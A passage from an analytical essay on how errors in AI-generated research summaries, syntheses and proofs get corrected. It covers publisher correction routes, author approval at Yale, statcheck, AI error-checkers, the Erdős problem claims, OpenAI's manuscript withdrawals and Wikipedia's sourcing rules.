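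ACM argues that the summaries are worth keeping because they bring in more readers. Davidson and Graves explain that the summaries use less technical language than abstracts do, so that people can find relevant papers and go on to read them. ACM also points to automatic fact-checking and to experts who scored summaries before the launch. These are sensible precautions, but scores from a sample cannot show which of the other summaries are wrong. *SciSummary Partners with ACM to Bring AI Summarization to 300,000+ Research Papers* (Heckel, 2026) announces that SciSummary is processing more than 300,000 papers for ACM. Even if only 1 percent of the summaries contained errors, that would be about 3,000 summaries.

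An author who wants a correction now writes to ACM from an institutional address, and staff reprocess the summary. The address is an easy way to confirm who is writing, but requiring it excludes some authors who have retired or left research, unless ACM accepts other proof. Other authors may never see the summaries, because they are part of the Premium edition. More than 3,100 institutions receive that edition through their publishing agreements with ACM, but an author elsewhere may need a subscription.

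Reprocessing a summary to fix one error can introduce another. If an author reports that a summary gives the wrong number of participants, and staff run the system again, the new version may correct the number but omit a limitation that the old one included. The author has approved neither version. Staff could avoid this by changing only the faulty sentence, or by sending the new summary to the author before it goes online. Nelson would go further and let authors edit the summaries themselves.

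### Who has to act first

A publisher can ask for an author's approval before releasing a summary, release it and notify the author, provide a feedback button, or offer no way to request corrections. These options differ most in what happens when nobody acts, which will usually be the case.

Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 summaries and 100 of them contain an error. Assume that 30 percent of authors answer a message about their summary, and that 2 percent would find and check it without a message. Assume also that authors who check always notice an error and get it corrected. The 30 percent is close to WormBase's recent response rate, but the 2 percent is a guess.

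| Design | Who must act first | If the author does nothing | Summaries online | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The publisher | The summary stays offline | 300 | 0 |
| Notice with a right to object | The publisher | The summary stays online, unchecked | 1,000 | 70 |
| Feedback button | The author, who has to find the summary | The summary stays online, unchecked | 1,000 | 98 |
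| No route | Nobody can | The summary stays online, unchecked | 1,000 | 100 |

Requiring author approval keeps every error offline in this example, but it also withholds 630 correct summaries whose authors never replied. A feedback button removes hardly any errors. Readers can use it as well as authors, but few readers know a paper well enough to notice a subtle mistake.

Getting authors' approval will be hardest for a publisher with a large archive. Nelson points out that neither opt-in nor opt-out works for the many authors who can't be reached, since ACM's oldest journal began in 1954. According to the Library of the University of Latvia's *ACM Digital Library AI Summary and AI Podcasts*, the summaries cover almost all of ACM's journals and proceedings from the past five years. The problem may therefore be smaller for now, since most of those authors should still be reachable. The library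 also describes AI podcasts that each combine all the papers in a conference session. No single author could approve a whole podcast, but each could check the part about their own paper.

### Approval at Yale

Communications officers at Yale School of Medicine use a language model to turn research papers into plain-language summaries of about 400 words for the school's website. One of the paper's authors at the school must review and approve each summary before it goes online. The officer usually writes to the first or last author, starting with the last if both work there. The author receives a preview link and a Word document, because most people find it easier to edit a document than to describe changes to a web page. Officers use a template email to explain that an AI system wrote the text and to ask for a reply by a set date.

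Yale has several advantages over a publisher. Its officers choose which papers to summarise, preferring those from the past six months, and they write to colleagues whose profile pages will display a one-sentence version of the summary. The school's instructions do not cover authors who never reply, but summaries must be reviewed before publication, so unreviewed ones should stay offline.

An author's approval does not make such a summary neutral. The school publishes the summaries to showcase its research. Each one has sections called "Why It Matters" and "Implications", where an author and a press office have the same reason to leave a generous sentence in. The instructions also require a statement that Yale provided funding and support, whether or not the paper mentions any. A check of the summary's fidelity to the paper would flag that statement whenever the paper does not mention funding,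 even if the statement is true.

### A checklist for readers

In *Simple Checklists to Verify the Accuracy of AI-Generated Research Summaries* (2025), George Veletsianos, who studies educational technology, proposes that authors publish the result of their check along with the summary. Yale's authors, by contrast, check in private. His proposal is meant for researchers who post AI-generated audio or video about their own papers, for instance from Google's NotebookLM. He also urges journals to consider requiring a checklist for AI-generated supplementary material.

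He offers a ten-item version for academic audiences and a six-item version for the general public. Both begin with a statement that names the AI tool and the date, confirms that the authors reviewed the summary, and links to the paper. The academic items include the research question, the study design, the results, the terms used and the main limitations. One item requires that the conclusions stay within the study's scope, which addresses the overgeneralisation that Peters and Chin-Yee measured. The authors can note any problems on a line at the end.

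The list tells readers more than a label such as "AI-generated" does, and it reminds authors to look for omissions, which they often miss. But the template comes with every item ticked and the sentence "It accurately represents our work" already written, so an author in a hurry could paste it under a summary after a quick glance. In a discussion of the proposal on an open education forum, one reader remarked that a first review often feels reasonable and asked how deep it goes. Leaving the boxes empty would help a little. Asking for the page that supports each main finding would help more, since nobody can supply that without opening the paper.

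A checklist also covers only one version of a summary. If a publisher reprocesses the text, the author's ticks no longer apply, so the publisher has to remove them or ask the author to check the new version.

An essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter proposes that an AI system draft a structured summary of each new paper, meant for machines, and that the paper's authors correct it. Later AI systems could then draw on the corrected text. This could prevent some errors before any publisher displays them, but it would do little for papers already in the archive.

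### What other publishers do

In November 2023, two years before ACM's launch, the biology preprint server bioRxiv began posting every new preprint with three AI summaries, for lay readers, scientists in other fields and experts, according to LaLIST's *Broadening audience, increasing understanding* (2023). The company ScienceCast generated them from the full text. Its announcement (ScienceCast, 2023) mentions no way for authors to check a summary or decline one. Some authors found their summaries lacking and asked bioRxiv to remove them, according to Open Pharma's *Weekly digest*, which cites a report in Nature. Some authors will evidently complain even without a designated way to do so, but only if they happen to look at their summaries.

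bioRxiv's summaries do not compete with the abstract as ACM's did. When Nelson looked in May 2026, he found them behind a tab called "Automated Services". For one preprint the two versions he measured had 88 and 107 words, against 219 in the abstract. A more recent preprint had no AI summaries at all, and he could not tell whether the service was still running as planned.

bioRxiv's *q.e.d Science* (2025) announces a pilot of a newer tool that gives authors AI reviews of their manuscripts if they choose to have them. Authors who request an AI text know that it exists and have a reason to read it. The same arrangement would work for summaries of new papers, but a paper would have no summary unless its authors asked for one.

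The publisher Policy Press relies more on software. Stanley interviews people involved in its pilot for the website of KGL, the contractor that built the system. Several AI agents assess each summary for accuracy, readability and structure, and the developers also compared the output with human-reviewed reference texts. The publisher's feedback shaped the tone and terminology. Such checks can catch many errors before anyone sees them, and they take none of the authors' time. But KGL is selling the service, and the interview can't replace an independently measured error rate.

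### Six emails from an editor

A notice requires little of the people who receive it. On 31 March 2026, for example, the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to all six scholars whom a retracted article had falsely cited. One of them, the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, had seen invented citations in her students' work, but the email surprised her. She told Retraction Watch that the editor had acted in "an exceptionally thoughtful and caring manner", and that she suspects most such citations never come to light.

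The editor had already found the article, proved that the citations were false and argued for a retraction, so the six did not have to do this work or answer the emails. A publisher could send the same kind of message when a text misreports a real paper, adding the sentence in question and asking the author whether the correction is right.

Few editors would have to write many such emails. The affected papers in the audit by Topaz and colleagues averaged fewer than two invented references each, so for most articles an editor could finish the emails in an afternoon.

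Other journals have been much slower. In November 2025, Springer Nature's *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published a paper that cited a nonexistent *Nature* article and credited it to a cofounder of Retraction Watch. A year later the journal still had not updated the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026). An ordinary author can expect little from a complaint if a cofounder of the best-known news site about retractions has to wait that long.

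### What publishers do not report

None of these publishers appears to have released figures on how well its correction route works. Davidson and Graves give no number of complaints, corrections or rejected requests. Without these numbers, readers cannot tell whether ACM's summaries improved after December 2025 or authors stopped looking at them.

A count of complaints would not be enough to show how often summaries are wrong, because it also depends on how many authors notice errors and report them. If ACM received 300 justified complaints about 300,000 summaries, one summary in 1,000 might be wrong, or one in ten might be wrong and only one affected author in 100 noticed and reported it. To estimate the error rate, a publisher could send a random sample of summaries to the papers' authors each year and publish the share with errors, along with the response rate.

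Just as little is known about latency, the time from a claim's appearance to its confirmation or correction. Williams-Hoffman needed several weeks to get one number changed, and nobody knows whether that is typical. Latency should be measured from the day the summary goes online, because readers are exposed to the error from then on, even if the author finds it a year later. ACM's generation dates make this possible for its own site, provided it keeps the date of the first version when staff reprocess a summary.

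There also seems to be no record of whether corrections reach copies elsewhere. ScienceCast announced that it would put audio versions of bioRxiv's summaries on its website, so a correction on one site would also have to be made on the other. The legal database HeinOnline adds its AI summaries to downloaded articles. Rutgers University Libraries show the summary on the second page of the PDF and repeat HeinOnline's advice not to cite it. A lawyer who saved an article before a correction will still have the old summary. According to HeinOnline's *Article Summaries FAQ*, each summary has a date stamp, which is the only hint that a newer one may exist.

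## Public review after release

If a publisher ignores an author's objection, the author can still raise it in public. This doesn't change the text, but it warns later readers and may embarrass the publisher into making a correction. Researchers have long raised objections in letters to journals. Since 2012 they have also been able to use PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, and some fields have specialist forums.

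### Who hears about the criticism

Anyone can comment on a paper on PubPeer, under their own name or anonymously. Anonymity protects critics from retaliation and legal threats. Moderators expect comments to be based on facts that others can verify. PubPeer tries to email the paper's corresponding author, who can reply on the same page. Its browser extension alerts people to comments when they open the paper elsewhere.

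If a PubPeer commenter points out that an AI-written review misreports a 2016 trial, PubPeer emails the review's contact person, not the researchers who ran the trial. The researchers will probably hear about it only if a colleague tells them or they follow up an automatic citation alert. Chatbot answers and AI-generated boxes on publishers' websites don't have a PubPeer page, because PubPeer organises comments by paper. Williams-Hoffman could have commented only under her own article, which was not the text that needed correcting.

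Journal letters are more formal. *Letters to the editor on the Zika virus* explains that an international committee of editors requires medical journals to let readers respond to articles, and holds that authors must answer substantive criticism. Each journal sets its own limits. After a reader objected to PLoS Medicine's rules, *Editors' Reply* (Barbour, Cohen and Yamey, 2005) relaxed the four-week deadline but kept the 750-word limit, because the editors thought longer letters would stray off topic.

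In *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022) checked the rules at 330 journals, 15 from each of 22 disciplines. Only 207 (63 percent) accepted critiques. The median limits were 1,000 words and 12 weeks after publication, and the strictest were 175 words and two weeks. A source author who discovers a faulty citation seven months after publication would be too late at most journals that set a deadline.

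Few papers receive a critique even where journals allow it. Hardwicke and colleagues randomly sampled 2,066 articles from 2018 in journals that accept critiques, and found critiques of 39 of them (1.9 percent). There were 58 critiques in total. Authors replied to 44, and in 41 of those replies they said their conclusions were unchanged.

### What critics get back

In 2010 Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues examined online responses to 350 research papers in the medical journal BMJ. Readers of 105 of the papers had raised a problem that could invalidate the research or make it less reliable, and the authors had replied in 47 cases (45 percent). About the same share of authors filled in FlyBase's form in its first year, although at BMJ the criticism was public and the authors' reputations were at stake. Authors were no more likely to answer severe criticism than mild criticism.

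The journal's editors judged the replies more favorably than the critics did. On a scale from 1 (fully addressed) to 3 (not addressed), the editors gave the replies an average of 1.4 and the critics gave them 2.3. Both groups had an interest in the outcome, since the editors' journal had published the papers and the critics had written the objections.

Ben Goldacre's team had a worse experience with five leading medical journals. They compared the outcomes reported in new clinical trials with those the researchers had promised to report, and wrote a letter about each of 58 trials that fell short. The journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected all the letters they received. In *COMPare*, the team reports that many trialists replied at length but made inaccurate statements about correct reporting, and often resorted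 to denial, distraction or personal criticism. The team was judging replies to its own letters, so an independent reader might have been kinder. When the team wrote again to correct the trialists' statements, The Lancet published two of its letters and the remaining two journals published none.

Public comments don't reliably lead to corrections either. José Luis Ortega and Lorena Delgado-Quirós studied 17,244 papers with comments on PubPeer and concluded in 2023 that journals had issued a notice for only 21.5 percent of those that deserved one. They used the comments to infer which papers deserved a notice. Some comments may have been mistaken, but such errors are unlikely to explain most of the shortfall.

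Science Chronicle (2025) cites a study of COVID-19 research in which the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints and 139 days for journal articles. Both medians exclude faulty papers that nobody has retracted. Other researchers continue to cite faulty papers before they are retracted. According to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*, a Springer Nature journal published the study in May 2025, and it received hundreds of citations before its retraction.

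### Fifty thousand automated reports

The closest precedent for machine-generated queries to authors dates from 2016, when Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University, posted reports on about 50,000 psychology papers to PubPeer. He had generated the reports with a program called statcheck, and many authors learned of them from PubPeer's automatic emails.

Statcheck, which Michèle Nuijten and Sacha Epskamp developed, relies on psychologists reporting their tests in a standard format, such as:

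t(28) = 2.60, p = .04

The 28 reflects the size of the sample, and 2.60 is the test result. Together they determine p, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. Statcheck recalculates p from them and compares it with the printed value. Here it would get .01 and report an inconsistency. It treats the inconsistency as more serious if only one of the two p-values is below .05, the usual threshold for a significant result.

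The author in this example may have done nothing wrong. Researchers who run three tests often multiply each p-value by three to allow for the extra chances of a fluke, and three times the exact value here rounds to .04. The psychologist Thomas Schmidt said such corrections were one source of false alarms. The German Psychological Society complained that authors had no chance to respond before the reports appeared, and that a report stayed online even if the flagged number turned out to be right.

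Hartgerink defended the reports as useful to both readers and authors. He also posted them for papers in which statcheck had found no problem, so a report was not in itself an accusation. Errors were common enough to justify looking for them. Nuijten and colleagues had found at least one inconsistent p-value in half of the psychology papers they examined, and one in eight had an inconsistency that might have changed a conclusion. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so a dispute about a p-value is much easier to settle than one about whether a sentence "oversimplifies" a study.

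Nuijten and colleagues later estimated that statcheck wrongly flags between 0 and 4 percent of correct results, depending on its settings and on what counts as an error. The share of papers affected could be much higher, because Hartgerink's collection averaged between 13 and 14 results per paper (688,112 results from 50,845 papers). At a 4 percent rate, if false alarms were randomly distributed, about 41 percent of papers with 13 correct results would get at least one. In practice they cluster, because an author who adjusts one p-value usually adjusts several, so fewer authors would have false alarms to explain, but each would have more of them.

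Some psychology journals have since put Statcheck to a less contentious use. They run it during peer review, so that authors can correct or explain a number before the paper is published. Nuijten and Jelte Wicherts found that errors declined faster at two such journals than at similar ones without the check. Anyone who sends AI-generated claims to source authors could likewise ask before publishing, and should be able to delete a query that turns out to be mistaken.

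### AI systems that look for errors

Language models can search for many more kinds of error than statcheck can, but they also raise more kinds of false alarm. In Nature in March 2025, Elizabeth Gibney described two projects that handled this in opposite ways. One, the Black Spatula Project, is named after a paper on toxic chemicals in black plastic kitchen tools, in which a multiplication error made a safety limit wrong by a factor of ten. Its volunteers had analysed about 500 papers and were writing to the affected authors privately. The volunteers estimated that about one alarm in ten was false.

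The other project, YesNoError, had analysed more than 37,000 papers in two months and listed the flagged ones on its website, many before a human had checked them. Nick Brown, who studies research integrity at Linnaeus University, looked at 40 of those papers and found false alarms in 14. Those authors had their papers publicly flagged because of a model's mistake, such as overlooking a figure.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated table entries, in papers from leading AI conferences and journals. Experts reviewed 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2 percent. The checker reported an average of 5.9 mistakes per NeurIPS 2025 paper. At 83.2 percent precision, an author who received the full list for one of these papers would find about one false alarm, and most of the real mistakes would be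 minor.

None of these projects seems to have published how many authors replied or how many agreed with the criticism. The false-alarm rates come from models more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better. But a long list of trivial queries wastes an author's time even if every query is correct.

### Problems listed as open

Public review of AI-generated mathematics has been much faster. Much of it takes place on a website where Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, then announced that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called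 this "a dramatic misrepresentation" in a reply quoted in Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025), and Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which Bloom's site listed as "open" only because he did not know of a solution.

Bloom could correct the claim quickly because he knew what his label meant. The people who had solved the problems were less likely to speak up, since some may not have known they had solved anything. According to Scientific American, Google's Gemini found a passing remark in a 1981 paper that settled an Erdős problem, though the writer had not realised it. Such an author cannot recognise an AI system's "new" solution as their own work until someone else points it out.

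The site also handles corrections through its comment sections, which Bloom added in August 2025. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts how Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted an AI-generated proof for Problem 333 early on Christmas morning. He believed it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem entirely on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. Erdős died in 1996, so Barreto could not have asked him to check the claim. Barreto accepted the correction and asked other users to search the literature more carefully.

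Critics on the forum are sometimes wrong too. In November 2025 Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and had nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics, posted an argument he had worked out without AI. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, replied the same day that it contained a flaw. After a rapid exchange, van Doorn convinced him that the argument was right. If Tao had sent his objection as a journal letter, the disagreement might have taken months to resolve.

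The mistake about "open" problems has recurred. Early in 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind used Gemini to examine 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, Tao warns that nobody may have seriously tried some of the easier problems, however old they are. AI systems have since solved much harder ones, including Erdős's unit distance problem in May 2026, but readers still need to check whether someone has already published a solution.

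### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. One of the three dealt with Weil classes, a well-known test case for the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize Problem.

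金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that OpenAI attached an explanation to each withdrawn manuscript and revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and updating a reference. A spokesperson said OpenAI welcomed scrutiny from mathematicians and would withdraw papers it could not repair.

It isn't clear who found the sign error. If an outside mathematician did, public review worked about as fast as it can. But OpenAI could have caught the error before publishing if its own staff or one of its models found it. Either way, OpenAI deserves credit for the quick withdrawal, especially compared with the *DARU* journal, which had not updated a paper with an invented reference after a year.

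Three withdrawals after one day are weak evidence of how many of the 722 manuscripts contain errors, just as complaints are weak evidence of how many AI summaries do. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, which leaves roughly 400 without it. In *OpenAI maths release*, Constantin (2026) quotes mathematicians who advise OpenAI calling the publication "the beginning, not the completion". A group of professional mathematicians replied, in a statement that Tao shared, that nobody had asked for this work and that the mass release was a display of power rather than scholarship. The company's decision to publish left hundreds of specialists with papers to check, though they had no say in it.

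### What a checked proof leaves to people

Lean, the program used for most of these computer checks, verifies that each step of a proof follows from the definitions and earlier steps, so it catches any sign error that breaks an argument. People still have to decide whether the definitions mean what mathematicians take them to mean. If a formal statement leaves out a condition, a much simpler object may satisfy it, and Lean will accept a valid proof of something other than the intended claim.

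This nearly happened with quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of another Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI had given the proof to five physicists and mathematicians to check, including Arthur Jaffe, who had co-written the official description of the problem.

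*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. A proof checker such as Lean would not have caught either problem, because it does not compare a theorem with its announcement or a proof with the literature.

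The check took about a month, and the committee kept the proof secret for part of that time. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reports that mathematicians were pressing for its release by early November. The committee planned to publish the Lean version before the 1,147 pages of text. In the committee's November statement, Douglas and colleagues still defend a short hold so that readers get a result together with an account of what it establishes, but they also accept that a group should not set the policy it applies. They released all the remaining material, marked as unassessed, and called for an open discussion among physicists.

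A secret check also keeps out most of the people whose work the proof uses. Five experts can judge whether a definition is standard, but they may not recognise every borrowed argument. A public release can prompt these people to come forward within days, as it did in August 2026, when OpenAI published ten results by its model Astra. One improved the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space with a very large number of dimensions. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Steven Miller of Yeshiva University complained that the proof depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and he accused the company of misconduct.

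A second result, in group theory, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, described the key step as "creative and at the same time elementary". Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, but that it was an exaggeration to say in the press release that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI changed that wording and promised small updates to the paper.

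Miller has an interest in being credited, so his complaint is stronger evidence of overlap than of misconduct. Other mathematicians can compare the two texts and decide for themselves, which isn't possible when the disputed work is unpublished. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* notes that two human researchers were already working on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow when OpenAI assigned its agents to the problem. One of the two, Tristan Buckmaster, says the company took up the method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and there is no published paper that could resolve the disagreement.

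OpenAI has also tried consulting a source author in advance. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved that when players must win many copies of a quantum game at once, their chance of success shrinks at least at a certain rate, but he left open whether it shrinks much faster. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that he and a few others received a write-up of an AI-generated answer a couple of days before it became public. He was too busy to look at it but presumed it was correct, partly because there was supposed to be a Lean proof. The sender should not count that as an author's approval, and a couple of days is too short for this kind of check.

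### Famous claims and ordinary ones

Nearly all of these corrections concern results that were already famous or that OpenAI had promoted. The chance that public review catches an error depends heavily on how many people read the text. If n qualified readers each have a chance r of noticing the error and reporting it, and do so independently, then:

chance that someone reports the error = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

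If each reader has a 1 percent chance of reporting an error, the chance that at least one reader reports it is 99 percent with 500 readers and 18 percent with 20. The real gap is probably wider, because readers are more likely to report an error in a famous claim. A mathematician who finds a hole in a Millennium Prize proof will make the news, while few people will notice a corrected sentence in a literature review.

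Expert attention is also limited. Nine leading mathematicians wrote comments on a single AI-generated proof for the unit distance problem. But Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI system wrote the proof, checked it and produced the text. He expects that no human will ever read them. Some of the best readers are also leaving, including Tao, who has stepped away from the Erdős forum to get on with his own work.

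Public review is less reliable for a sentence in an AI-written literature review than for any of these proofs. The sentence has no proof code, and perhaps a dozen people would notice if it misreported a particular trial. Most of them will never open the review. If nobody complains, the public record doesn't show whether the sentence is correct or just hasn't had a qualified reader.

As with publishers' summaries, a random sample would help tell these apart. OpenAI could pick 30 of its 722 manuscripts at random, pay specialists to check them, and ask the people who wrote the closest earlier papers whether the credit is fair. If the specialists found no serious errors, it would be reasonable to conclude that fewer than about one in ten of the manuscripts contain a serious error that such a check would find. That is a modest result for a lot of work, but the result would also apply to manuscripts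 that nobody had thought to read.

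## Open editing on the Wikipedia model

Anyone who notices an error on a wiki can correct it, whereas a critic on PubPeer or the Erdős forum can only ask someone else to fix the text. Wikipedia has worked this way since 2001, and its volunteers have written rules for most of the resulting disputes. Those rules give researchers less say over statements about their own work than one might expect.

### How a wiki would handle an AI synthesis

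If the AI summary that called the diabetes drug dulaglutide "effective and safe" were on a wiki, any reader could delete "and safe", add the doses and the 26 weeks, and explain the change in a short note. The page would change immediately. The page history would keep the old version, the time of the edit and the account that made it, so anyone could compare the two versions or restore the old one.

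Another editor might put "safe" back. On Wikipedia, the two would then have to discuss the disagreement on the article's talk page, which is public. Anyone who undoes other people's changes more than three times on one page within 24 hours risks a block. If the two editors can't agree, they can invite others to comment.

Editors usually settle the argument with a published source. If someone has challenged a statement, or is likely to, whoever wants it in the article has to cite a published source for it. The editor who deleted "safe" would not have to prove that the drug is dangerous.

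Wikipedia's editors also may not combine several sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. This rule would restrict AI syntheses more, because a literature review exists largely to draw such conclusions, and many readers want it for that reason. A wiki for AI syntheses would probably have to allow these conclusions, label them as the AI system's own, and let experts dispute them on the talk page.

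### What the rules allow a source author to do

On Wikipedia, experts may edit articles in their field and cite their own papers, as long as the citations are relevant and not excessive. If in doubt, they should propose the citation on the talk page. People with a conflict of interest should disclose it and request changes on the talk page instead of making them. This rule mainly targets companies and covert paid editing. Even experts may not rely on unpublished knowledge.

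This last rule makes little difference when the author's objection is based on the paper. Williams-Hoffman could have pointed to the 51 measurements in her published methods, so editors would not have needed to take her word for it. The rule matters when the author knows something the paper leaves out, which is also when an author is hardest to replace.

### Philip Roth and *The Human Stain*

The best-known test of the rule involved the novelist Philip Roth, whose book *The Human Stain* (2000) is about Coleman Silk, a professor who has hidden his black ancestry. Several critics thought Silk resembled Anatole Broyard, a literary critic who had passed as white. In August 2012 Wikipedia's article on the novel attributed this view to the critic Charles Taylor and included Roth's denial from an earlier interview.

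The ed17 (2012) reconstructs the dispute in *Author criticizes Wikipedia article; Wales attacks UK government proposal*, an article for The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors. An anonymous editor who claimed to be Roth's biographer deleted the paragraph. Within a minute someone restored it, asking "Can you verify that?" The anonymous editor deleted it again 19 minutes later, and another editor then spent two hours expanding the article to include more critics and Roth's denial. Roth's representative also wrote to Wikipedia. According to Roth's *An Open Letter to Wikipedia*, an administrator replied on 25 August that "the author is the greatest authority on their own work", but that Wikipedia required secondary sources.

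Roth published the letter on The New Yorker's website on 7 September. He explained that the real inspiration was his friend Melvin Tumin, a Princeton sociologist. Tumin had asked whether two students who never came to class were "spooks", meaning ghosts, without knowing that they were black and that the word was also a racial slur. He needed months to clear his name. By the afternoon of 7 September, according to the Associated Press (2012), Wikipedia's article included Roth's comments.

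Roth had a reasonable complaint. He knew where his character came from, and the administrator agreed that he knew best, but he still had to write a long public letter to be heard. Few scientists could get such a letter published in The New Yorker. The administrator also seems to have been stricter than the rules, which allow people's own published statements as sources about themselves. The article already cited an interview with Roth for his denial, so a post on his own website might have been enough.

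Wikipedia's defenders had a good case too. The Longest Now's *Open Letterer* (2012), a blog post hosted by Harvard, quotes an editor who found nothing wrong with the article, because the section covered the novel's critical reception. Critics had seen a resemblance to Broyard, whatever Roth intended. According to The ed17, Roth had apparently never told the Tumin story in public before. No editor could have known it, and readers could not have checked a version from an anonymous account.

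The rule delayed the publication of what Roth knew by about two weeks, then made it available to everyone under his name. It also stopped an author from deleting criticism he disliked. But a scientist without Roth's fame might have given up, and the knowledge would have been lost.

Taylor, not Roth, was the source author of the disputed sentence. In his review, Taylor wrote that Roth must have been thinking of Broyard, and he also called Silk a singular creation. Wikipedia turned this into the somewhat stronger claim that Broyard must have partly inspired the novel. Taylor might have had his own objection, but nobody seems to have asked him.

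A site that publishes AI syntheses could avoid most of this trouble by letting source authors publish what they know in signed, dated notes beside the claims. Readers could see who added the information, and other editors could cite it.

### Encyclopedias run by experts

Other encyclopedias have tried to give experts more control. Nupedia, which Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started in 2000, put each article through a seven-step review. They launched Wikipedia in 2001 to supply Nupedia with drafts, and within a year Wikipedia had about 20,000 articles. Sanger later founded Citizendium, where contributors used their real names and expert editors could approve articles. At Scholarpedia, invited experts write the articles, other experts review them, and a curator, usually the author, decides on later changes.

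| Project | Who approves the text | Output | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nupedia | Expert reviewers, before publication | About two dozen finished articles | Closed in 2003 |
| Citizendium | Expert editors, after publication | Roughly 17,000 articles, about 160 of them approved | Lost most of its contributors within a few years |
| Scholarpedia | Peer reviewers, then the article's curator | About 1,800 reviewed articles by 2018 | Outlived Nupedia, but stayed small and concentrated in a few sciences |
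| Journals that publish reviewed Wikipedia articles | Journal reviewers, then Wikipedia's editors | Dozens of articles | Still a niche, but Wikipedia keeps the text up to date |

The journals in the last row combine the two models. *PLOS Computational Biology* began publishing peer-reviewed "Topic Pages" in 2012 and copying them to Wikipedia. *WikiJournal of Medicine* also sends existing Wikipedia articles to reviewers and publishes a fixed version that researchers can cite. This gives authors a publication for their CV and Wikipedia a text that experts have read. *RNA Biology* came closest to involving source authors. In 2008, it began requiring authors who described a new family of RNA molecules to also draft a Wikipedia article about it.

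AI probably would not have saved Nupedia. A language model could have written its drafts in an afternoon, but volunteers would still have had to take them through seven steps of review. An AI synthesis that must wait for expert approval has the same problem, and the faster the system writes, the longer the queue becomes. Scholarpedia did better, probably because its authors signed their articles and could treat them as publications, while experts get no such credit for checking a sentence in someone else's review article.

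### Gene articles by machine

The first serious comparison of AI-written and human-written encyclopedia articles favoured the AI system. In December 2023 FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, released WikiCrow, which drafted articles for more than 15,000 human genes that had no proper Wikipedia article. It searched for papers, gathered passages from them and wrote articles with citations. In 2024 Michael Skarlinski and colleagues at FutureHouse tested an improved version on genes that Wikipedia already covered. Biologists checked statements from both sets of articles without knowing which were AI-written.

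They found that the cited source did not support 13.5 percent of WikiCrow's statements and 24.9 percent of Wikipedia's. Another 3.5 percent of WikiCrow's statements and 13.6 percent of Wikipedia's had no citation. Among cited statements, the sources supported about 86 percent of WikiCrow's and 71 percent of Wikipedia's.

FutureHouse was testing its own product, and gene articles are an easy comparison because few people read or edit them. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that open editing will fix an AI synthesis. Anyone could have corrected those articles for years, yet a quarter of their statements still had citations that did not support them, a higher share than Baethge and Jergas found in medical texts.

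WikiCrow ran on models that are now more than two years old, and when Al Kalbani and colleagues tested newer tools, experts found them largely accurate. But a better model does not guarantee good sourcing. Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, has more citations than Wikipedia, but *What did Elon change?* (2025) finds that it largely dropped Wikipedia's restrictions on poor sources. Some Grokipedia articles cited conversations with Grok, the chatbot that writes them.

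### Wikipedia's rules for AI text

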